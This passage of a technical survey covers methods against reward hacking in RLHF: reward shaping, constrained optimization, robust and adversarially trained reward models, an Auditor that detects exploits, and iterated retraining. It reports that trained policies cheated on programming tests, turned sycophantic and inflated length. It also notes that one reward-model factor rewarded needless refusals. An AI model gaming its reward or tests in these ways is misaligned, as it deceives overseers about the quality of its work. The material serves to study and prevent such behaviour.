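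How flat the reward needs to be depends on β. At β = 0.005 with the raw reward, the odds of a response at z = 6 against one at z = 5 are about 7 × 10⁸⁶ times as high under π* as under π₀. With the sigmoid, they are 2.3 times as high, and no response, however high its score, can gain more than a factor of 3.8 over the one at z = 5.

### What shaping changed in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend using the sigmoid of the centered score as the reward. They call the method Preference as Reward because, under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(z) is the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, with β = 0.005 throughout. The AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates against the supervised model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

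| Reward | AlpacaEval | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Standardized | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipped | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| WARM, five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The clipping limits that failed followed the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling of 5 did reduce overoptimization.

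The success of min-max scaling suggests that much of the benefit came from smaller rewards rather than the sigmoid's curve. Shrinking the rewards at a fixed β strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, and raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the unshaped reward also improved the win rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the sigmoid beats a well-tuned β. Longer runs provide better evidence for the sigmoid, because its win rate held up in a second pass over the data while those of min-max scaling and WARM declined.

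Applying a sigmoid to the raw score did much worse than first centering the score on a single reference response. Using ten references instead of one added little benefit.

Fu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward still to come. Very large rewards make its predictions, and therefore the policy's updates, erratic. They prove an upper bound on the variance of the critic's targets, but the bound is a million at their discount factor of 0.999. Leaving aside the KL penalties, a much tighter bound follows from the fact that a final reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

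Tests with other models fit this explanation. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma 2 9B collapsed when trained with PPO on the unshaped reward, and its win rate fell to zero. The proxy reward collapsed too, so the last stage was a training breakdown rather than overoptimization. The sigmoid prevented this collapse. Qwen3 4B did not collapse even without shaping, and shaping made little difference.

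The effect was also smaller under GRPO, likely in part because GRPO has no critic. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which undoes much of the flattening. For four responses with z = 5, 6, 7 and 8, the sigmoid rewards differ by less than 0.007, but after the division the best response has an advantage of 0.91, compared with 1.34 for the raw scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% without shaping and ended near 62% with it. DPO reached about 74%.

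The sigmoid also flattens rather late. Predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 (z = 1.4) and became unreliable above that, but the sigmoid's slope at z = 1.4 is still 64% of its maximum. Fu and colleagues concede that shaping did little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so it matters less when training stops.

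### The chance of beating a reference

The log-sigmoid comes from a different question: what should the policy's target be if all one wants is a good response? Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, define a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference. A natural target is then π₀ conditioned on the response being good. By Bayes' rule this is proportional to π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y), and an exponent of 1/β on the second factor controls how strongly the target favors good responses. The KL optimum has the form π₀ · exp(u/β) for a reward u, so the two match if

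u = log P(good | x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so at β = 1 the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by about 10. The log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model can hardly distinguish two such responses reliably, so the smaller shift seems more sensible.

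Under the same interpretation, several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, can be combined by adding their transformed rewards. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum acts as a logical AND: if the judgments on each property are independent given the prompt and response, it is the log probability that the response is good on every property.

For example, one response might beat its references 90% of the time on both properties, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores both add up to 4.39. The transformed sum favors the balanced response because its chance of being good on both properties is 0.81, 1.8 times the other's 0.45.

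Wang and colleagues tested this on a small PaLM 2 policy with reward models of 220 million parameters. For harmlessness, the references were variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the scores of the supervised model's responses to each prompt. They varied β and compared policies at equal KL divergence, which is fairer than comparing them at equal β. The transformed reward gave higher win rates at every divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. It also greatly reduced how often the policy formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a professional, both of which the raw rewards encouraged.

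Both parts of the transformation were needed, because centering alone changed nothing, as expected from the algebra, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the policy has learned much, and if it is too high, the policy stays on the nearly straight part of the curve. The choice of reference may be relevant to the log-sigmoid's poor results in Fu and colleagues' test, where its reference was also the 85th percentile while the sigmoid's references were ordinary responses.

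Summing the transformed scores for the two properties also beat weighted sums of the raw scores under best-of-n and at small KL divergences. Little overoptimization happens in those settings, so the gain probably comes from the AND effect. At larger divergences, the raw sums deteriorated and the gap widened.

### Bounding each response or only the average

A reward between 0 and 1 rules out the unlimited gains that heavy-tailed errors allow. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy raised the probability of a set of extreme responses from 10⁻⁸ to 0.001 and gained about 20 in mean reward for 0.01 nats. If every response's reward lies between 0 and 1, the same change gains at most 0.001. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain of any policy:

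gain in mean reward ≤ √(KL/2)

At 0.01 nats that is 0.07.

The limit has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who instead bounds the average, and maximizes

σ(E[r(x, y)]) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy in the example has a mean reward of about 20, and σ(20) is within a hundred-millionth of 1, so the first term can hardly increase. The policy can still improve the objective by reducing its KL divergence. By exploiting a still larger error in one response out of 100,000, it keeps the same mean reward with a KL divergence of just 0.00015 nats. If quality is light-tailed, every near-optimal policy is therefore only about as good as π₀.

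Bounding each response's reward limits the size of an error, but a bad response can still score higher than a good one. If a bad response has a shaped reward of 0.99 and a good one 0.95, the KL optimum at β = 0.005 favors the bad one by a factor of about 3,000.

Bounding the reward flattens its gradient near the bounds. *SHIFT* (2026), which trains video generators, tried applying a sigmoid to the reward model's output. The rewards clustered near 0 and 1, the differences within each group nearly vanished, and training stalled. The method subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would have rescaled the differences. The paper instead used the raw scores and clipped the advantages. Clipping limits the size of each update but not the score that the policy eventually reaches.

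A hard cap has a related drawback. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that capping reduced reward hacking but gave excellent and merely acceptable responses the same reward, and sometimes did worse than no shaping.

### Holding each component near its threshold

When the reward is a sum of several components, each may stop tracking quality at a different score, so stopping training at a single point would be a compromise between them. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) set a separate threshold for each component and train the policy to reach but not exceed it.

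They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using a reward with two components. One, METEOR, measured how closely the generated line's wording matched the real next line. The other used a classifier to check whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score was the average of six automatic measures of wording and diversity. They chose these measures because optimizing the components too far could lower the gold score, and did not intend them to model human preferences.

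To find the thresholds, they trained policies on each component alone, without a KL penalty, and recorded both component scores and the gold score during training. In each case the gold score rose and then fell. The two components are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the other. They therefore fitted a polynomial surface to the gold score as a function of both component scores and took the thresholds from its highest point, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These joint thresholds worked better than those found for each component separately.

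The most successful version stays as close to π₀ as possible while holding each component's average score vᵢ at its threshold θᵢ. It does this through a Lagrangian,

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σ μᵢ · (vᵢ − θᵢ)

which the policy maximizes while the multipliers μᵢ move the other way:

μᵢ ← μᵢ + η · (θᵢ − vᵢ)

Suppose that both multipliers are 0.10 and the step size η is 5, and that the current policy scores 0.19 on METEOR and 0.52 on intent. The update is

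METEOR: 0.10 + 5 · (0.23 − 0.19) = 0.30

intent: 0.10 + 5 · (0.48 − 0.52) = −0.10

METEOR now counts three times as much as before, and a higher intent score lowers the reward. Ziegler and colleagues adapt β on the same principle, to hold the KL divergence near a target.

For fixed multipliers, the optimum is π₀ · exp(Σ μᵢrᵢ), up to normalization. This is an ordinary KL optimum for a weighted sum of the components, so the constraints find the weights during training but don't make new kinds of policy possible. The method still scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though the weights and the thresholds were each chosen using ten trial runs. It also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too low made performance plateau at a lower level, and setting them 10% too high brought back overoptimization.

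The multipliers can be hard to control. Moskovitz and colleagues passed them through a tanh function to keep each weight between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh is about 0.1 at a weight of 0.95, so the weight responds at most a tenth as fast there as it does near zero and stays high after the policy has met its target. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced tanh with clipping when they reimplemented the method as a baseline for their behavior-supported regularization.

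The updates can also make the scores and multipliers oscillate, and the standard theory guarantees only that their averages converge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with an update that anticipates the next step, so that the final policy itself converges.

A larger practical difficulty is that setting the thresholds requires gold scores. Even with a single learned reward model, Dai and colleagues had to train an unpenalized policy and plot its scores against those of a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation by adjusting the thresholds during a single run, twice as long as usual, and querying the gold score each time the policy reached a new pair of thresholds. The range of achievable thresholds was small, which made the search easier. Anyone who can make such queries could also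 use them to choose a checkpoint, which is simpler. Constraints have the greatest advantage over choosing a checkpoint when several reward components peak at different times.

The constraints apply to average scores, so they have the same loophole as bounding only the average. If a component has heavy-tailed errors, the policy closest to π₀ that meets that component's threshold may do so through a few responses with enormous scores. This couldn't happen in the experiment because METEOR and the intent score lie between 0 and 1. With an unbounded reward model, bounding each response's reward before setting a threshold would be safer.

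### A penalty on the policy's last layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, change the reward using a signal from inside the policy. As the final layer processes a token, it turns one vector into another. The group defines the layer's energy loss as

ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and averages it over the tokens of a response. Energy loss rose during PPO in all the models they tested, and it rose most for responses that GPT-4 flagged as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, therefore maximizes

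r(x, y) − η · |ΔE(policy) − ΔE(supervised model)|

EPPO computes the supervised model's value for each prompt once, before training. The next table gives EPPO's wins and losses with Llama 3 8B, as judged by GPT-4. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68%–12% | 66%–13% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 51%–20% | 57%–18% |
| PPO with length penalty | 58%–16% | 46%–22% |
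| Ensemble mean | 57%–16% | 52%–20% |
| Ensemble minimum | 45%–23% | 56%–18% |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 49%–21% | 40%–24% |
| WARM | 53%–19% | 43%–23% |

EPPO won more often than it lost against the KL penalty in every comparison across four models and four test sets, though once by only 36% to 34%. Miao and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty restricts every change in the policy's output, while their own penalty allows changes that don't affect energy loss. They had no gold reward model, so their evidence comes mainly from GPT-4's judgments.

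Their theoretical explanation is weaker than these results. They prove an upper limit on how much information a response carries about its prompt, which grows with the average of (ΔE + α)². They argue that a rise in energy loss lowers this limit, making responses less relevant. But they define α as the average output norm minus the average input norm, which equals the negative of the average energy loss. The limit therefore depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, and it doesn't change if energy loss rises by the same amount for every prompt. A measured link between excessive energy loss and less relevant responses in three models is better support for the method.

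The argument does not rule out exploits that leave energy loss unchanged, and training under the penalty favors them. A developer who uses EPPO should therefore not rely on energy loss as a warning sign in the same run.

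## Training reward models that are harder to exploit

Reshaping the reward limits how much a policy gains from the reward model's errors, but the errors remain. Developers can also try to remove errors when they train the reward model, by changing its data, architecture or loss. Many of these changes target a known weakness, such as a preference for long answers. A policy can still exploit weaknesses that nobody has noticed, so a method is more useful if it also helps against those.

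### Pairs that break a shortcut

A reward model learns a shortcut when an irrelevant feature predicts the labels. If the longer response won 70% of the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry loss falls when the model uses length as a clue. One remedy is to add comparisons in which the clue is useless. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method of this kind named RRM, which compares responses to a prompt with random responses to other prompts. The relevant response should win whatever its length, and since both lengths come from the same pool, the longer response wins only half of the added pairs. With k added pairs for every original one, the longer response wins this share of all comparisons:

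(0.7 + 0.5k)/(1 + k)

The share is 57% for k = 2 and 53% for k = 5. Developers don't have to identify the feature, because the added pairs dilute any clue that is equally common in relevant and irrelevant responses. But these pairs are decided by relevance alone, so a large network could learn to check relevance and still prefer the longer of two relevant responses, which is the kind of comparison it makes during policy training.

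Counterfactual pairs deal with that case directly. A developer rewrites a response so that only one irrelevant feature changes, and labels the two versions a tie. If Δ is the difference between their rewards, the loss is

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

which is lowest at Δ = 0, so training pushes the two scores together. The developer must know which feature to vary and must be able to vary it without affecting quality.

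### Searching for failures

Bukharin and colleagues' own method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to find the weaknesses. It uses two reward models, the target r₁ and a second model r₂, with scores scaled to the same mean and spread. For each response the attacking policy earns

r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ is above the supervised model's average for that prompt

r₁ − C, otherwise

where C is large enough that the second case always pays less. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates as terrible. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ between 8 and 12. With equal weights, the attacker can earn as much from good responses that the two models like to different degrees, and its success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

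A filter keeps only the attacks for which r₁ − λr₂ is unusually high compared with the supervised model's responses. Each remaining attack is the rejected response in a new pair, with an above-average response from the supervised model as the preferred one, so the pairs need no human labels. The group added about 1,000 pairs, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked again. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

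Before such repairs, large public reward models were easy to exploit. People judged 50 attacks on each of three models and confirmed 100% of those on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on its 340-billion-parameter model. Ordinary overoptimization produced successful attacks only 18% to 24% of the time. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation. Developers would be unlikely to think of checking for these flaws. The attacks barely transferred between models, so each reward model needs its own search.

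With human preference data and 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In a simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best checkpoint was only slightly better, and the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard reward model benchmark, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so this benchmark hardly reflected the gain in robustness.

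Adv-RM can't find a response that both reward models overrate. Its attacks fail after two rounds, but this shows only that one kind of attacker, judged by a second model that makes its own errors, could no longer find exploits. A separate approach retrains the reward model on the current policy's outputs to target errors on responses the policy actually produces.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) adds an adversarial term to the Bradley-Terry loss, equal to a multiple of the highest value any policy could reach under the reward model. The best policy has a known formula, so it doesn't need to be trained. Under some assumptions, the added term reduces to text-generation losses. In the practical version, the reward model keeps a second head that is still trained to generate text, which regularizes the embedding that both heads share.

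### A head for length and a bottleneck

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ODIN as one of the baselines in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. ODIN gives the reward model two heads and trains them to be orthogonal, to separate the effect of length from the rest of the preference. It addresses only the reward model's sensitivity to length.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, instead restrict how much information of any kind reaches the score. Their network turns each response into a normal distribution q over a short vector, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each coordinate. It draws a sample z from that distribution and computes the reward from z alone. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss is

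−log σ(r(z_a) − r(z_b)) + λ · [KL(q_a ‖ N) + KL(q_b ‖ N)]

where N is a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate adds (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)/2 nats to the KL divergence. A coordinate that is pure noise, with μ = 0 and s = 1, costs nothing, while one with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 costs 2.3 nats. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself.

Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences, but relevance in the loss depends only on the labels. If labelers favor long answers, length predicts the labels and can pass through. The filter should work better on weak cues that help a network memorize noisy labels. In a simulation with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward model, gold reward eventually fell under PPO with a standard reward model,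 especially when 25% of the labels were wrong. With InfoRM, gold reward rose throughout the run, with or without the wrong labels.

The compressed vectors also give a warning sign that doesn't depend on naming the exploit. Overoptimized responses appear as outliers among them, an effect that Miao and colleagues did not see in reward models without the bottleneck. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures this with the Mahalanobis distance,

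√((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m))

where m and S are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the supervised model's responses. A shift of 1 counts as a distance of 1 along a direction where those responses have a standard deviation of 1, and as 10 where it is 0.1. Ordinary RLHF responses stayed close to the supervised model's in these tests. A policy that improved far more might not, since the distance measures unfamiliarity and not quality.

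### Keeping the scores centered

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame overoptimization on the embeddings' lengths. A score is the product of the last-layer weights' length, the embedding's length and the cosine of the angle between them. In their experiments the weights' length stayed near 1, so the network widened the gaps between scores partly by making the embeddings differ more, and the embeddings' lengths became very uneven. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds one term:

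loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (mean score in the batch)²

They explain it with a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which would pull outliers back. That gradient doesn't follow from the loss. The added term depends only on the batch mean, so it pushes every score in the batch by the same amount, and a pair with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty. Averaged over random batches of B pairs, the term equals m² + v/B, where m and v are the mean and variance of the pairs' average scores. It therefore fixes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined and mildly discourages different constants for different prompts. The embeddings' lengths did become much more even in the experiments, but this algebra doesn't fully explain why.

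The group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against 3-billion-parameter reward models. With the ordinary loss, gold reward stalled in the second half of training, while with the added term it kept rising. This was a fairly mild test, since gold reward didn't collapse even with the ordinary loss.

RM-Bench is a benchmark that varies style separately from quality. In its hard pairs the worse response is longer and better formatted, and in its easy pairs style favors the better response. With λ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs, fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs and stayed at about 70% overall. This is consistent with the reward model relying less on style without becoming a better judge of content. A policy trained with λ = 0.001 wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained with the ordinary loss, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0%, compared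 with 8.4%.

Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of each pair's scores works in much the same way. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models for images and text, tested such a penalty but left it out of its default recipe.

### Scores built from non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the last layer with a sum of 1,024 factors:

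r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

Here θ_k measures how strongly the response shows factor k, Φ_k is a weight shared by all responses, and neither can be negative. The model learns a distribution for each quantity. The loss adds a small multiple of the KL divergence between these distributions and exponential priors, which peak at zero. Both this term and the activation function encourage the network to use few factors.

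On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, even though this design does not explicitly address length. The method added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

The factors are easier to inspect than an ordinary embedding, and one of them could lead the model to reward needless refusals. Its strongest example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor is labeled as mishandled safety in Duan and colleagues' analysis, yet it has one of the 20 largest weights. Since no weight can be negative, showing this factor more strongly raises a response's score, other things being equal. The model can penalize a needless refusal only by giving it lower values on the other factors.

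In a best-of-n test with n up to 405, gold reward fell as n grew under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the non-negative one. The gold model was trained on the same collection of preference data as the proxies, so it may share their biases. For the PPO tests, the paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the two starting models across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores average out to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Nearly all of the first gain comes from two benchmarks. One is a trivia benchmark, where the rise from 33% to 72% may reflect a change in answer format. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and its starting model 31%. These results show that the reward model is usable, but they don't measure how far it delays a decline.

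### A detector that gates the reward

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to detect exploitation from the reward model's embeddings. They also train a policy, the Hacker, to get high scores in ways that the Auditor doesn't detect, and they train the Auditor on the Hacker's latest responses and its most deceptive earlier ones.

Not every high-scoring Hacker response is an exploit, so the method selects examples by

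S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C is the cosine between two directions in the embedding, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's responses score 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, because the Hacker's response seems to improve on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, which marks the Hacker's response as suspicious.

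A new policy then trains with PPO on the gated reward

r(x, y) · A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. The best γ was 2 or 3. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and exploits 5% to 7%. The formula needs positive scores. An exploit with a score of −2 and A = 0.2 would get −0.08 at γ = 2, more than a genuine response with a score of −1 and A = 0.9, which would get −0.81.

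The next table compares this method with others on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary PPO raised the average length of summaries from 142 to 341 tokens. It also raised sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%, and cheating on programming tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. The first three columns show how much of each increase a method prevented. The last column shows how much of PPO's gain in helpfulness the method kept in the sycophancy experiment.

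| Method | Length | Sycophancy | Test cheating | Helpfulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 40% | 41% | 25% | 74% |
| Ensemble mean | 61% | 53% | 31% | 64% |
| ODIN | 75% | 57% | 35% | 65% |
| InfoRM | 68% | 71% | 39% | 59% |
| Adv-RM | 72% | 60% | 39% | 81% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 79% | 73% | 46% | 74% |
| Auditor | 92% | 93% | 73% | 98% |

ODIN did best on length among the methods that don't use the Hacker, as expected. It also prevented more than half of the rise in sycophancy, which has no obvious connection to length. But it lost about a third of the helpfulness gain, so the policy may have learned less from the reward. The same may be true of InfoRM. Adv-RM's benefits are harder to attribute to reduced learning, since it kept more of the helpfulness gain than the KL penalty did and prevented more of every exploit.

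The Auditor had an advantage that the other methods lacked. Its examples of genuine responses had passed a check against each task's true metric, so it received some information about the very weakness under test. A fairer test of unnamed weaknesses is to train it on one exploit and measure the others:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Test cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
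| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Test cheating | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Protection carried over almost fully between sycophancy and length, but only weakly to or from test cheating. The exploits also carried over. Training a Hacker only to cheat on programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

The Auditor's reported accuracy differs between two tests. In one, it ranked a genuine response above an exploit 82% of the time on average. In the other, it misclassified only 4% to 9% of genuine responses and 4% to 9% of exploits. Error rates that low imply that it would rank the genuine response higher at least 85% of the time on every task, so the two tests can't have used the same responses.

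Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, whereas the Auditor checks every response during training. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, so the gated reward is another fixed, learned function, and a policy that trains against it for long enough may find responses that exploit both networks. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the Auditor may also miss exploits that resemble the preferred responses, as well as faults in the preference data.

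## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Every method in the last section freezes the reward model before the final policy trains against it, so the policy can still drift towards responses that nobody has labeled. In iterated RLHF, developers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, ask people to compare them, refit the reward model, train the policy further and repeat. Online variants of DPO follow the same loop without a separate reward model. In the coverage theory above, comparing the current policy's own responses brings its coverage coefficient back to 1, but the coefficient starts to grow again as soon as the policy changes.

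### Comparisons on the current policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran this loop continuously to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. While an agent acted and learned from the reward model's predictions, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behavior, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. They asked for most labels early, halving the rate each time the number of training steps doubled.

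"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tried collecting every label at the start of training, to find out whether the timing mattered. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led to strange behavior. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies went on endlessly.

Anthropic used a slower version for a chat assistant, with rounds lasting about a week. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the need for retraining to the reward model's poor calibration at high scores, probably caused by a shortage of labeled responses good enough to earn them. In each round, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from the best available policy, combined the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. Since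 reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's responses, Anthropic deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

A controlled test compared two 52-billion-parameter policies, trained with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's comparisons all involved responses from early models. The second policy's comparisons were split equally between early models, best-of-n sampling and the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more data. The test doesn't separate the effect of the iterated policies from that of best-of-n sampling.

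The comparisons also became harder as the responses improved. The final reward model agreed with the labelers on 74% of held-out comparisons from early models, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from iterated policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the iterated policies still didn't match the reward model's predictions.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how overoptimization changes from round to round. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model for labels. In each of four rounds, they added comparisons on 1,000 prompts and then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

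A developer who runs such a loop has to decide what to carry over from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues varied three choices:

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling did best |
| Reward model | Latest; mean or minimum of all so far; average of their weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
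| Starting policy | Supervised model; previous policy; a point between the previous policy and its own starting point | The supervised model was most reliable |

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. When each round's policy started from the supervised model, gold reward stayed positive at those distances by the fourth round under all three ways of handling the data. Pooling's advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

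Pooling also gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first, which should reduce overoptimization by itself. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed more than 1,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so the first round, which used only 1,000, may have been an easy baseline to beat. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons are better evidence for fresh data, because they too improved greatly on the first round, without a larger training set.

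Coverage suggests why keeping the old data alongside the new helps. If k policies contribute equally to the pool, the pool's probability for any response is at least 1/k of each policy's probability for it, so every contributing policy has a coverage coefficient of at most k, which is 4 in the last round. With only the latest data, the newest policy has a coefficient of 1, but earlier policies may have very large coefficients. A policy that restarts from the supervised model has to pass through the region where those earlier policies were, so the reward model needs to be accurate there too.

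When each round continued from the previous policy, the policies overoptimized in the second round and didn't recover. Their mean gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged training had also reduced their variety, which limited later rounds. Starting from an interpolated policy, as WARP does, led to steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover. A better reward model can't easily repair a policy that has already collapsed, so early stopping still matters within each round.

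Combining reward models helped more when the proxies were larger. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, taking the mean or minimum over the reward models from all rounds performed almost as well as pooling the data.

For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and Wolf and colleagues found that some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but their distributions still separated at high KL divergence in every round. The experiment used small models and can't show whether more rounds would eventually remove the remaining errors.

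### When the policy shapes its next reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy's responses determine the next reward model's training data. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on an exploit that is harder to detect. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyze this feedback as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds.

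Let θ be the policy's weights, φ*(θ) the reward model's weights after it has fitted that policy's responses, and J the policy's usual objective. Changing θ affects J directly, and it also affects J through the next reward model:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary training follows only the first term, because PPO treats the reward model as fixed. Including the second term is equivalent to training on the reward

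r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

where I(x, y) is the influence of a response, meaning how the fitted weights φ* would shift if it counted slightly more in the data, and ḡ is the average gradient of the reward with respect to φ over the policy's responses. The added term therefore estimates how much refitting on a response would raise or lower the policy's average score.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving this term out causes "alignment collapse", in which the policy produces bad responses with high scores and refitting on them reinforces the errors. Accurate labels on those responses should lower their scores, but a reward model too simple to represent true quality can't correct one error without creating another. In the paper's tests with small networks, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked capacity, and adding capacity could substantially improve ordinary iterated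 training. The main test also kept only the latest 50 samples and replaced five at each update, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they discarded nothing.

The added term is only partly a correction, because it favors whatever will raise the policy's future scores, and those scores still come from the reward model. If good and bad responses share a feature, refitting on good, underrated responses also inflates the scores of the bad ones, and the policy's bonus for producing the good responses can come partly from that inflation.

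Calculating the exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every reward model weight. The method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), replaces it with each response's effect on its own score. For a reward model trained by squared error to predict a true value U, the correction is

−γ · (r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights and γ sets the strength. Suppose that ‖∇r‖² is 0.5 and γ is 1. A response that scores 3 but is worth 1 drops to 2, while one that scores 2 and is worth 2.5 rises to 2.25 and overtakes it.

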